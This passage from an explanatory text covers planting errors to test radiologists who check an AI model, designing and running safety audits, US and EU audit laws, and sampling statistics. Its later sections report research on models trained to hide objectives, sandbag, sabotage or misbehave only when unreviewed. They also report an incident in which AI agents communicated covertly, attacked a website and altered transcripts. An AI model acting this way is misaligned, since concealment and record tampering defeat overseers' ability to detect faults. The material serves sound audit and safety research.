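where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The formula assumes that every decision is independent, but a careless radiologist will be careless on many images. To correct for this, the hospital multiplies by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of planted errors per person and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people.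 With 20 errors each and a *ρ* of 0.1, which is a guess until the hospital has data, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 261 decisions, or 14 radiologists.

Doubling the planted errors to 40 per person would reduce this only to 12 radiologists, so adding people would help the test much more than adding images. A hospital with four radiologists can't run the test alone, but seven hospitals of that size could run it together if they used the same model and course. Colleagues may tell each other what they learned, which would make the course look less effective than it is.

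A single hospital can still use the 60 images to check individuals. A reasonable pass mark is rejecting at least 16 of the 20 wrong outputs and no more than 4 of the 40 correct ones. A radiologist who catches 90% of such errors would meet the first requirement 96% of the time, and one who catches 60% would meet it only 5% of the time. If the test had only three wrong outputs, the radiologist with the 60% rate would catch all three 22% of the time. A radiologist who rejects 5% of correct outputs would meet the second requirement 95% of the time, and one who rejects 25% would meet it less than 2% of the time.

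A radiologist whose true rate is exactly 80% would fail the first requirement by chance more than a third of the time, so anyone who fails narrowly should get a second attempt on new images before the hospital draws conclusions. If most people fail after the course, the hospital should check the course and working conditions before blaming the radiologists.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The model misses 70 collapsed lungs in 20,000 X-rays a year, so a test with 20 missed cases at that rate would need about 5,700 images. In the 60-image test, errors are common and radiologists know they are being watched. A radiologist who overlooks errors under those conditions is unlikely to do better at the end of a night shift, but one who finds them all may still miss rare errors in ordinary work. Planting errors among the daily images, as airports do with threat image projection,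 would be closer to real conditions but take much longer to give a usable score.

After the test, the hospital should show each radiologist every planted error and the correct reading. Otherwise, they could learn the mistakes the test was meant to detect. In Vicente et al. (2025), people classified tissue samples with an AI that made systematic errors, and they kept making the same errors when they later worked without it.

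No experiment described here supports a particular interval between tests, so the hospital has to choose one based on its own results. It could test people before they first use the model and again after three months. If scores haven't dropped, a yearly test is probably enough, but if they have, the hospital should test more often and add practice. It should also retest people immediately after any update that changes the model's error rates for any subgroup. Each test needs new images, because radiologists will remember the old ones.

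## Planning a safety audit

Radiologists who pass the 60-image test can catch the model's mistakes, but the hospital may still ignore their reports of them. A safety audit can find this out. It is a systematic examination of a system, or of the organisation that makes or uses it, against stated criteria. Whoever commissions one has seven choices to make before it starts, and they largely determine what the auditors can find. The hospital's plan might look like this:

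| Choice | The hospital's plan |
|---|---|
| What to audit | The model as radiologists use it, and the records behind it |
| Criteria | The data specification, including the minimum sensitivity for collapsed lungs without a drain |
| Auditor | A radiologist and a statistician from outside the hospital |
| Access | The model, the test images, the decision log, incident reports and staff |
| Payment | A fixed fee, due whatever the result |
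| Who sees the report | The hospital's board and its radiologists, in full; patients, in summary |
| Bad finding | The model goes off at once if it falls below the minimum; managers have 30 days to fix anything else |

### What AI audits took from older ones

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Investors needed an independent accountant to check on the professional managers who ran large companies. AI audits use the same arrangement because a developer knows far more about its model than its customers do. They also borrow from later accounting practice. Since the 1980s, financial auditors have examined how a company controls its risks, as well as whether its past transactions were in order. Companies also began to divide the work of controlling risks among managers,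 internal auditors and external auditors.

Workplace safety audits began in 19th-century Britain, where factories were dangerous and unions wanted a way to hold employers to account. Auditors compare a business's practices with its policies and the law, using interviews as well as checklists. Most accidents in engineered systems come from flawed requirements or the way people handle the equipment, so safety auditors look especially closely at an organisation's culture.

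AI audits also inherited some weaknesses. Safety auditors depend on the company's cooperation and often struggle to get evidence. Mökander also cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. An audit of that kind would give the hospital only nominal safety and might make it less watchful.

### What to audit

An audit of the data needs few resources and can happen early. It would reveal the hospital's shortage of undrained cases before anyone relied on the results. The auditor also has to test the model itself, which is easy to repeat and requires little knowledge of the organisation. However, this does not show whether radiologists notice the model's errors, or whether children's X-rays reach a model meant for adults. To find that out, the auditor has to examine the deployed system, which takes longer and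 disrupts work, and the results may not hold at another hospital.

An audit of the organisation covers how people make decisions and whether they act on problems. Before the Tempe crash, no test of Uber's software could have shown that supervisors rarely watched the videos of their vehicle operators.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit should cover the whole organisation. It warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the company's overall risk. Software, computing hardware and management all contribute to that risk, and a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. An audit of the organisation alone can miss a bad model, because a company with excellent procedures can still have one. Mökander finds that researchers who test systems and researchers who assess management seldom talk to each other, and argues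 that a workable audit needs both kinds of work.

### Criteria

The simplest audit criterion is whether the organisation keeps its own safety promises. These are specific and easy to check, but a company can pass by promising very little. An auditor can also check compliance with legal requirements, which set the same minimum for everyone, though legislators update them slowly. Judging whether the precautions are adequate for the danger is the most useful test but the hardest to apply consistently, because competent auditors may disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

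*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as errors, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The paper also recommends that auditors be free to choose their own measures. If the hospital chose them, it might report only overall sensitivity, which would hide the weaker performance on patients without a drain.

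### Choosing and paying the auditor

Internal auditors know the system, cost less and can work all year round, but they report to the people whose work they judge. External auditors, who come from an independent body, are more credible to outsiders, but they need time to learn how the organisation works, and the organisation usually pays them. Government inspectors are not paid by the organisation and may have legal power to demand evidence, but they may lack the specialist skills.

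Having the organisation pay for its own audit is convenient and puts the cost on whoever creates the risk, but it also gives the auditor a reason to please the client. A fixed fee prevents the client from paying extra for a good result, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. One alternative is a levy on all developers, with a public body choosing the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that contracts have standard terms so companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between the industry and audit work.

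### Access levels

An auditor's access level is what they may see and use. At the lowest level, they have only the access the public has, but this can be enough to find discrimination. Mökander describes an experiment in which researchers sent employers similar résumés under different names, and the résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Researchers can test any public AI system in the same way without the owner's permission.

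With the safety filters switched off, an auditor can see what the model would do for someone who got around them. Access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, lets the auditor study its internal workings or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Training data, internal records and interviews help the auditor find out what the company knew and what it did about it.

Giving auditors more access is not always worth the trouble. Auditors checking whether a hospital's model misses collapsed lungs, for example, have to run the model on labelled images, read the decision log and talk to radiologists, but they would learn little more about the misses from the model's weights.

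### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, to tell readers how far they can rely on the result:

| Level | What the auditor does | Confidence it gives | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Limited, since it depends on the company being honest and thorough | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
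| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Greater, and covers more than one system | A near-term goal |
| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions on trust and assesses the full range of systems, processes and risks | High, but cannot exclude serious deception | No |
| 4 | Verifies enough to catch a company that is trying to deceive | Can rule out any deception that would matter | No |

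The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Some evaluators already work at this level, so developers would not have to wait for new methods. But a level 1 audit can reach the wrong conclusion if the company withholds information, and it can miss dangers outside the system it examines, such as poor protection against theft. These gaps matter most at the companies with the most capable models, so the paper sets level 2 as the near-term goal for those companies. It doesn't yet recommend levels 3 and 4 because the necessary techniques and institutions don't exist, but it proposes research and pilot projects to develop them.

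### What outside evaluators receive

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how eight developers worked with outside evaluators. Five of them described some access:

| Developer | Deepest access to the model | Longest continuous test before release | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A version without safety training or filters | 2 to 3 weeks | After company review; freely for tests of the released model |
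| Google DeepMind | The normal model with safety filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Not given; company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI | A version without safety training or filters | More than 5 weeks | After company review |
| Anthropic | Early versions, before release | Not given | After company review |
| Z.ai | A version without safety training or filters | Not given | Freely after release |

The comparison found no mention of external testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators. Much of the information came from the companies' own answers to a survey, so it also needs to be audited.

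These evaluators had better access than the public, but only to a model, and only for a few weeks. None of the entries mentions weights, internal records or interviews with staff, which an audit of the company would need. OpenAI's outside testers finished after the company had put the model into broad internal use, too late to prevent any harm from that use.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a higher standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must give external evaluators adequate time and computing power, relevant training data, and access that can include the model's internal values and written reasoning. They may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission. A signatory doesn't need external evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable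 efforts.

### Reports and bad findings

The audited organisation should see a draft of the report so that it can correct factual errors, but it should not be able to change the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends full reports for the board and executives, and sometimes for regulators, with a shortened or redacted version for the public. Publication puts pressure on the company, but it may also make staff less frank with the auditors. At the hospital, the radiologists should get the full report too.

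Audit reports also go out of date, so the same paper recommends stating the conditions under which each finding holds and letting the finding lapse when they change. It also recommends combining occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as management, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of anything that changes daily. At the hospital, the finding on sensitivity would lapse when a new version of the model was introduced, but the finding on how managers handle complaints probably would not.

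Before it knows the audit's results, the organisation should decide how it will respond to a bad finding, as with the acceptance checks for data. The plan should also set a deadline for fixing problems that don't justify a shutdown.

### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Skadden. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

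The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire a third-party auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its framework and with the act's other transparency rules. Developers set their own danger thresholds, and auditors need not judge whether these are sensible.

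The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may forbid copying and note-taking.

The report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and list the auditors' conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version, although another clause provides for the possibility that they hold an unredacted one.

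A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The act gives nobody the power to withdraw a model because of a bad audit, so developers may fear bad publicity more than the penalties.

### California's rules for auditors

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. A law signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary status called "independent verification organization" for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028, and must consider whether the audited company controls the auditor and whether the auditor depends on it operationally. The auditor may charge the company reasonable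 market rates, but the fee can't depend on the findings. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a defendant's audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive, which gives companies some reason to get audited.

The other law sets up a public register of auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering from 1 January 2029. Covered audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not take on a client if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. According to Mondaq, they also may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and was responsible there for the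 subject of the audit. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules.

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brings some deadlines forward. The agency must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. The register must also open in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether verifiers should work permanently inside AI companies and whether leading models should have a government-verified "kill switch".

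A third state, Virginia, may follow. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the state has told a legislative commission to investigate licensing AI auditors and recommend a bill.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Under the accord, which copies the accountants' division of work, managers set up controls, an internal team checks them, an external auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The National Law Review points out that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to publish a report.

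The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, which it owns) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls. The auditors will therefore be hired up to a month before some of the standards they would naturally audit against are in place. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

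### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require annual compliance audits much like those in Illinois. It would go much further for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, who would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether their precautions are adequate and report at least every six months.

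The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test can settle that comparison, and an expert in biological weapons may not know how to value the benefits.

The bill is more specific about bad findings. The verifier sends the report to the government and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the company to suspend the model. Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day.

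The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors from both parties but has not become law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The office of its lead sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, says it would set a single national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first endorsement of such a federal requirement.

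### Conformity assessment in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. Mökander notes that the 2021 proposal called for an independent third party to assess specific high-risk systems. Article 43 of the final act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, do the assessment themselves. They check their own quality management and technical documents, then declare that the system complies. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved.

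If other EU safety laws already cover a product, its assessment follows those laws. Medical-device law would almost certainly require a notified body to assess the hospital's model if a company sold it in the EU, but a company could sell a recruitment model without any outside assessment.

Self-assessment is cheap and uses the people who know the system best. Buyers should give it the same weight as any other assurance from the seller.

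### Private firms or government

The main argument for private auditors is that they can hire specialists and change their methods quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* doubts that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity or agility. Some of its authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which test models for AI companies and would benefit from a larger market for audits. Their concern about capacity is reasonable, but governments do have some expertise. The Future of Life Institute lists the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart among the evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-5.

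The argument for government audits is that the auditors would be independent of the company. The National Law Review observes that an evaluator hired and paid by the company is obviously different from one appointed by a public agency. Supporters of private auditing reply that auditors have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But fear for its reputation did not stop the firm from approving them. Government inspectors also face pressure, because a government may want its national industry to succeed.

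Several proposals combine private and public roles. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, supports letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies verify what they claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises American accounting firms. It would have the power to revoke accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. This gives verifiers a reason to be careful, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless one could keep its licence for years. The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may be necessary to get anyone to take the job but removes another reason for care.

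Under all of these American measures, the company still chooses its own auditor. Having a regulator assign one from a licensed list would probably make audits more independent than replacing private auditors with civil servants would.

### Access against security

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Auditors may also work for competitors. But an auditor who sees only what the developer selects can't tell whether the developer left something out.

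*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that careful arrangements can resolve most of this conflict. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors only the results. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms. The auditors would have to trust the AI system, which is harder if the audited company built it.

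Some security measures hinder an audit more than others. Having to read documents on the company's premises is only inconvenient. A ban on taking notes, which Illinois permits, makes it hard for anyone to check the auditor's reasoning later. It may also be hard to reconcile with California's ten-year rule on records if a company wants one audit to serve both states. The FRONTIER Act would require restrictions on its licensed verifiers to be narrowly tailored, and would require the verifiers to describe any important limits on access in their reports. The hospital can adopt the same rule at no cost. If it refuses to let the auditors see its incident reports, they should tell the board so on the first page of their report.

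## Carrying out the audit and reading its results

The hospital has settled who will audit its model, against which criteria, and how it will respond to a bad finding, so the outside radiologist and statistician can begin. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, divide an audit into five stages, each with its own documents:

| Stage | What the auditors do | What they produce |
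|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could hurt | A review of the intended use and its likely social effects |
| Mapping | Find out who builds and runs the system, and interview them | A list of the people responsible, interview notes, a first list of possible failures |
| Collecting documents | Gather the records of the data, the model and its development | A checklist of what exists and what is missing |
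| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results and a chart that ranks the risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the criteria and agree on repairs | A repair plan, a file of all the documents, a summary report |

Raji and colleagues wrote these stages for internal auditors, who work beside the developers before a launch. They expect the work to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Outside auditors need some extra steps because they don't know at first which model is running or whether the records are complete.

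### Scoping and mapping

During scoping, the auditors read the specification and look at how similar systems have failed, but hardly work with the model itself. Raji and colleagues compare two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens families for child abuse. The booth's errors mostly annoy customers, although they fall more heavily on people who smile differently, such as some autistic people. An error by the screening tool can break up a family or leave a child in danger. The tool therefore needs a much more thorough audit, and the right outcome may be to cancel the project.

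During mapping, the auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard engineering method in which people list every way they can think of for a system to fail and the consequences of each failure. The hospital can start from the hazards in its specification and add failures outside the model, such as a flag that never appears on the radiologist's screen because the network is down. The auditors use the list to decide what to test.

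Mapping can also reveal gaps in the audit team. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He argues that an audit team needs someone to match each role in the development team, or nobody can audit that role. The hospital has hired a radiologist and a statistician, but neither can examine the software that carries images from the X-ray machines to the model, so the team should borrow an engineer to do it.

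### Documents and interviews

The auditors check the documents they receive against a list of what the project should have produced. Documentation can reveal a weakness before anyone runs a test. In the photo booth example, the datasheet for the training images shows a fairly even split between the sexes, but only 22.1% of the people are over 46. If a document is missing, Raji and colleagues let internal auditors help write it afterwards. Outside auditors should only report the gap, because if they helped write the document they would be auditing their own work.

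Documents are of limited use without people to explain them. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to people. At the hospital, the auditors should talk to radiologists without their managers present and ask about particular events, such as the last mistake by the model that the radiologist noticed and what happened next. Such questions are harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Do you report the model's mistakes?", to which the easy answer is yes. The auditors can then put the same question to the manager who should have received the report.

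### Tracing decisions through the records

Next, the auditors take a sample of past cases and follow each one through the records. Suppose they choose 40 reports in which a radiologist said the model had missed a collapsed lung, and look for a manager's response to each. They find no response to 12 of them, which is the problem the hospital wanted the audit to look for.

Auditors should also start with patients whose collapsed lung showed up on a later CT scan, and check what the model's output was and whether anyone reported the miss. This can find misses that nobody reported, which a sample of incident reports would leave out.

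Auditors need to check that the records they receive are complete and unaltered. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them attacked the website Hugging Face. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part, reports that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and that its staff answered questions. But METR (2026) pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set in mid-August. The agents had also altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

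The hospital's auditors can compare the X-ray machines' log with the model's. If the machines logged 20,000 patients last year and the model's log has 19,400 entries, someone has to account for the other 600.

### Confirming which model is running

A test is of little use if the hospital uses a different model from the one the auditors tested. A hash function turns a file into a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so the auditors can confirm that the two model files are identical by checking that their codes match.

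Even when the files match, the systems can behave differently, because somebody may have changed the score at which the model raises a flag or how the software prepares the images. The auditors should therefore send a few dozen images through the hospital's normal route and check that the scores match those from their own copy. When a company runs the model on its own servers, this comparison may be the only one available. In that case, it is best to repeat it during the audit from ordinary customer accounts that the company cannot link to the auditors.

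### How many cases to test

The auditors most want to know how often the model misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. They might start with a random sample of 1,000 X-rays. Only 1% of the hospital's X-rays show such a case, so the sample would contain about 10, and by chance it could easily contain as few as 5 or as many as 17. Suppose it contains 10 and the model misses 3. The measured miss rate is 30%, but a model with a much lower or much higher true miss rate could also miss 3 out of 10.

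A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If auditors repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The lower limit, *p<sub>L</sub>*, is the rate at which three or more misses would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit, *p<sub>U</sub>*, is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

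$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^{k}(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p_U^{k}(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

Solving these gives about 7% and 65%. A targeted sample made up entirely of undrained cases does far better:

| Sample | Undrained cases | Missed | Measured miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random X-rays | 10 | 3 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Targeted | 200 | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

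Suppose the specification allows the model to miss up to 40% of undrained cases. The targeted sample shows that the model passes. The random sample is inconclusive, even though it requires five times as many X-rays and an expert has to read all of them to find the 10 undrained cases. If the specification allowed only 25% to be missed, the targeted sample would be inconclusive too. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the targeted sample's interval would take about 800 undrained cases, or four years' worth at this hospital.

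The interval reflects only chance variation in which cases were sampled. If the auditors found their 200 cases by searching old reports, the sample leaves out the cases that radiologists overlooked, and the true miss rate could be above 37%. The random sample is still useful for estimating the false-alarm rate. It has about 980 X-rays without a collapsed lung, and if the model wrongly flagged 49 of them (5%), the interval would run only from 4% to 7%.

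### The rule of three

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. Suppose the auditors check 300 randomly chosen X-rays and find that a radiologist read every one. This doesn't prove that no X-ray ever goes unread. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

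$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, auditors who run 300 tests and find no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At this hospital, a 1% rate would mean 200 unread X-rays a year, so the clean result offers limited reassurance. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 tests with no failures.

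The rule works only if the tests are independent and resemble the cases that matter. If all 300 X-rays came from weekday mornings, the auditor would learn little about night shifts. Asking a chatbot the same question in 300 slightly different ways is much closer to one test than to 300.

### Grading findings and following up repairs

Raji and colleagues grade each risk by combining how likely the failure is with how severe it would be. The hospital's audit might produce these findings:

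| Finding | Likelihood | Severity | Grade | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response to 12 of 40 reported misses | High | High | High | A named manager answers every report within two days |
| Two children's X-rays reached the model last year | Low | High | Medium | The software checks the patient's date of birth |
| Some entries in the decision log have no date | High | Low | Low | The team adds dates from its emails |

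Developers will want to know how good is good enough. For sensitivity, the minimum in the hospital's specification already answers this.

After 30 days the auditors should return to look for evidence that the repairs work, since a manager's assurance is no better evidence than the original procedure was. They could trace 20 new incident reports. If all 20 have a response, the rate of unanswered reports could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. That is probably an improvement on 12 out of 40, but the auditors should check again later.

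Repairs to the model itself need more testing because, as Raji and colleagues describe, changing any part of the training can alter the model's behaviour everywhere. After any retraining, the auditors would have to repeat the tests on every subgroup, using images that the developers have not seen.

The last document is the design history file, a practice borrowed from the medical device industry. It keeps all the evidence together so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions, including why the auditors accepted a repair.

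### Testing auditors with planted faults

When auditors find nothing, either the system is sound or they have missed something. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss faults by giving them systems whose faults are already known. Most experiments of this kind use language models.

In 2025 Anthropic ran an audit of a model that it had trained to exploit flaws in how an automated system scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams looked for the hidden objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model.

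That experiment had no clean models, so it could not show how often auditors raise false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included some. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave the three clean ones odd habits such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified only one correctly. They missed one sandbagger and flagged all three clean models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, about as many as random guessing would.

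Taylor and colleagues caution that the numbers are too small to give detection rates. Their auditors also faced opponents who were trying to fool them, so an honest developer's model might be easier to judge. They also found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. This sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it works better for uncovering hidden abilities than for identifying which models are sandbagging.

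### AI agents as auditors

Expert auditors are scarce, and nobody can give the same team the same puzzle twice. An AI agent can start afresh every time, so researchers can run hundreds of audits and calculate success rates. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent solved Anthropic's hidden-objective puzzle in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used the puzzle while developing the agent, so these rates may overstate the agent's ability.

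Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another AI to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the agent averaged 22.2% across all tools. The scoring was generous, because the agent could make 10 guesses and needed only one to be right. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

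Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped less than the varied prompts, and on some models they made the agents perform worse. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that weights and training data were decisive. The reason may be how the researchers planted the behaviours, since the tools helped more on models trained on documents describing the behaviour than on models trained on examples of it. The agents also misread good evidence. In one case, summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, which was the planted behaviour, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

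Companies that let customers adapt a model with their own training data face a related problem, because some customers use this to remove its safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, had an agent audit eight harmful adaptations and five harmless ones, with 20 audits of each for every set of tools. These are the detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

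| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the original and adapted models | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Both | 20.3% |
| Both, plus summaries of the data, tailored tests and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Questioning alone was almost useless because many of the adapted models misbehaved only when given a particular kind of prompt, which the training data could reveal. The 1% false-alarm rate is rough because it amounts to one false alarm in 100 audits (95% interval from nearly zero to about 5%), and all 100 audits were of the same five harmless models. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with the full set of tools fell to 6.2%.

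When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a company audits 10,000 adapted models, of which 100 are harmful. At the best rates in the table, the agent would catch about 56 of the harmful models and wrongly flag 99 harmless ones. Roughly two out of three alarms would be false, so a person would have to review each one before the company acted on it.

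People and agents can also carry out an audit together. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Anthropic tested its audit on three models that it had trained to sabotage the company's work and two that it had not. An AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models. The researcher classified all five correctly, while the agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly marked the incriminating transcripts for the other two, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

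The audit caught all three saboteurs, but with so few cases the 95% interval for the detection rate extends down to 29%. Anthropic also had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that a model might behave well whenever it recognised an audit.

AI agents have also begun to help investigate incidents. The Hugging Face inquiry, for example, relied heavily on them. *How good are slop vestigators* tested whether 12 current models could reproduce a human-written report on a different incident from its logs. The best covered about half of the report's 38 findings. More time usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score, for instance, rose from 29% after 10 minutes to 48.6% after two hours.

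The article also notes that an AI investigator could deliberately do poor work. The Hugging Face investigators acknowledged that their analysis was vulnerable to such behavior by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the experiments they were investigating. An auditor who uses AI should at least choose a model from a different developer and have people check a sample of its work.

### Why a clean result can be weak evidence

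*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a clean result from questioning may mean little. The researchers trained five pairs of models, in which one model had a hidden fault, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. They tried ten questioning techniques, collecting 100 answers per model with each, and could not tell the faulty models from the clean ones. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean answers would ordinarily indicate that a fault occurs in at most about 0.3% of cases, but the rule does not apply when the tests leave out the circumstances that trigger the fault.

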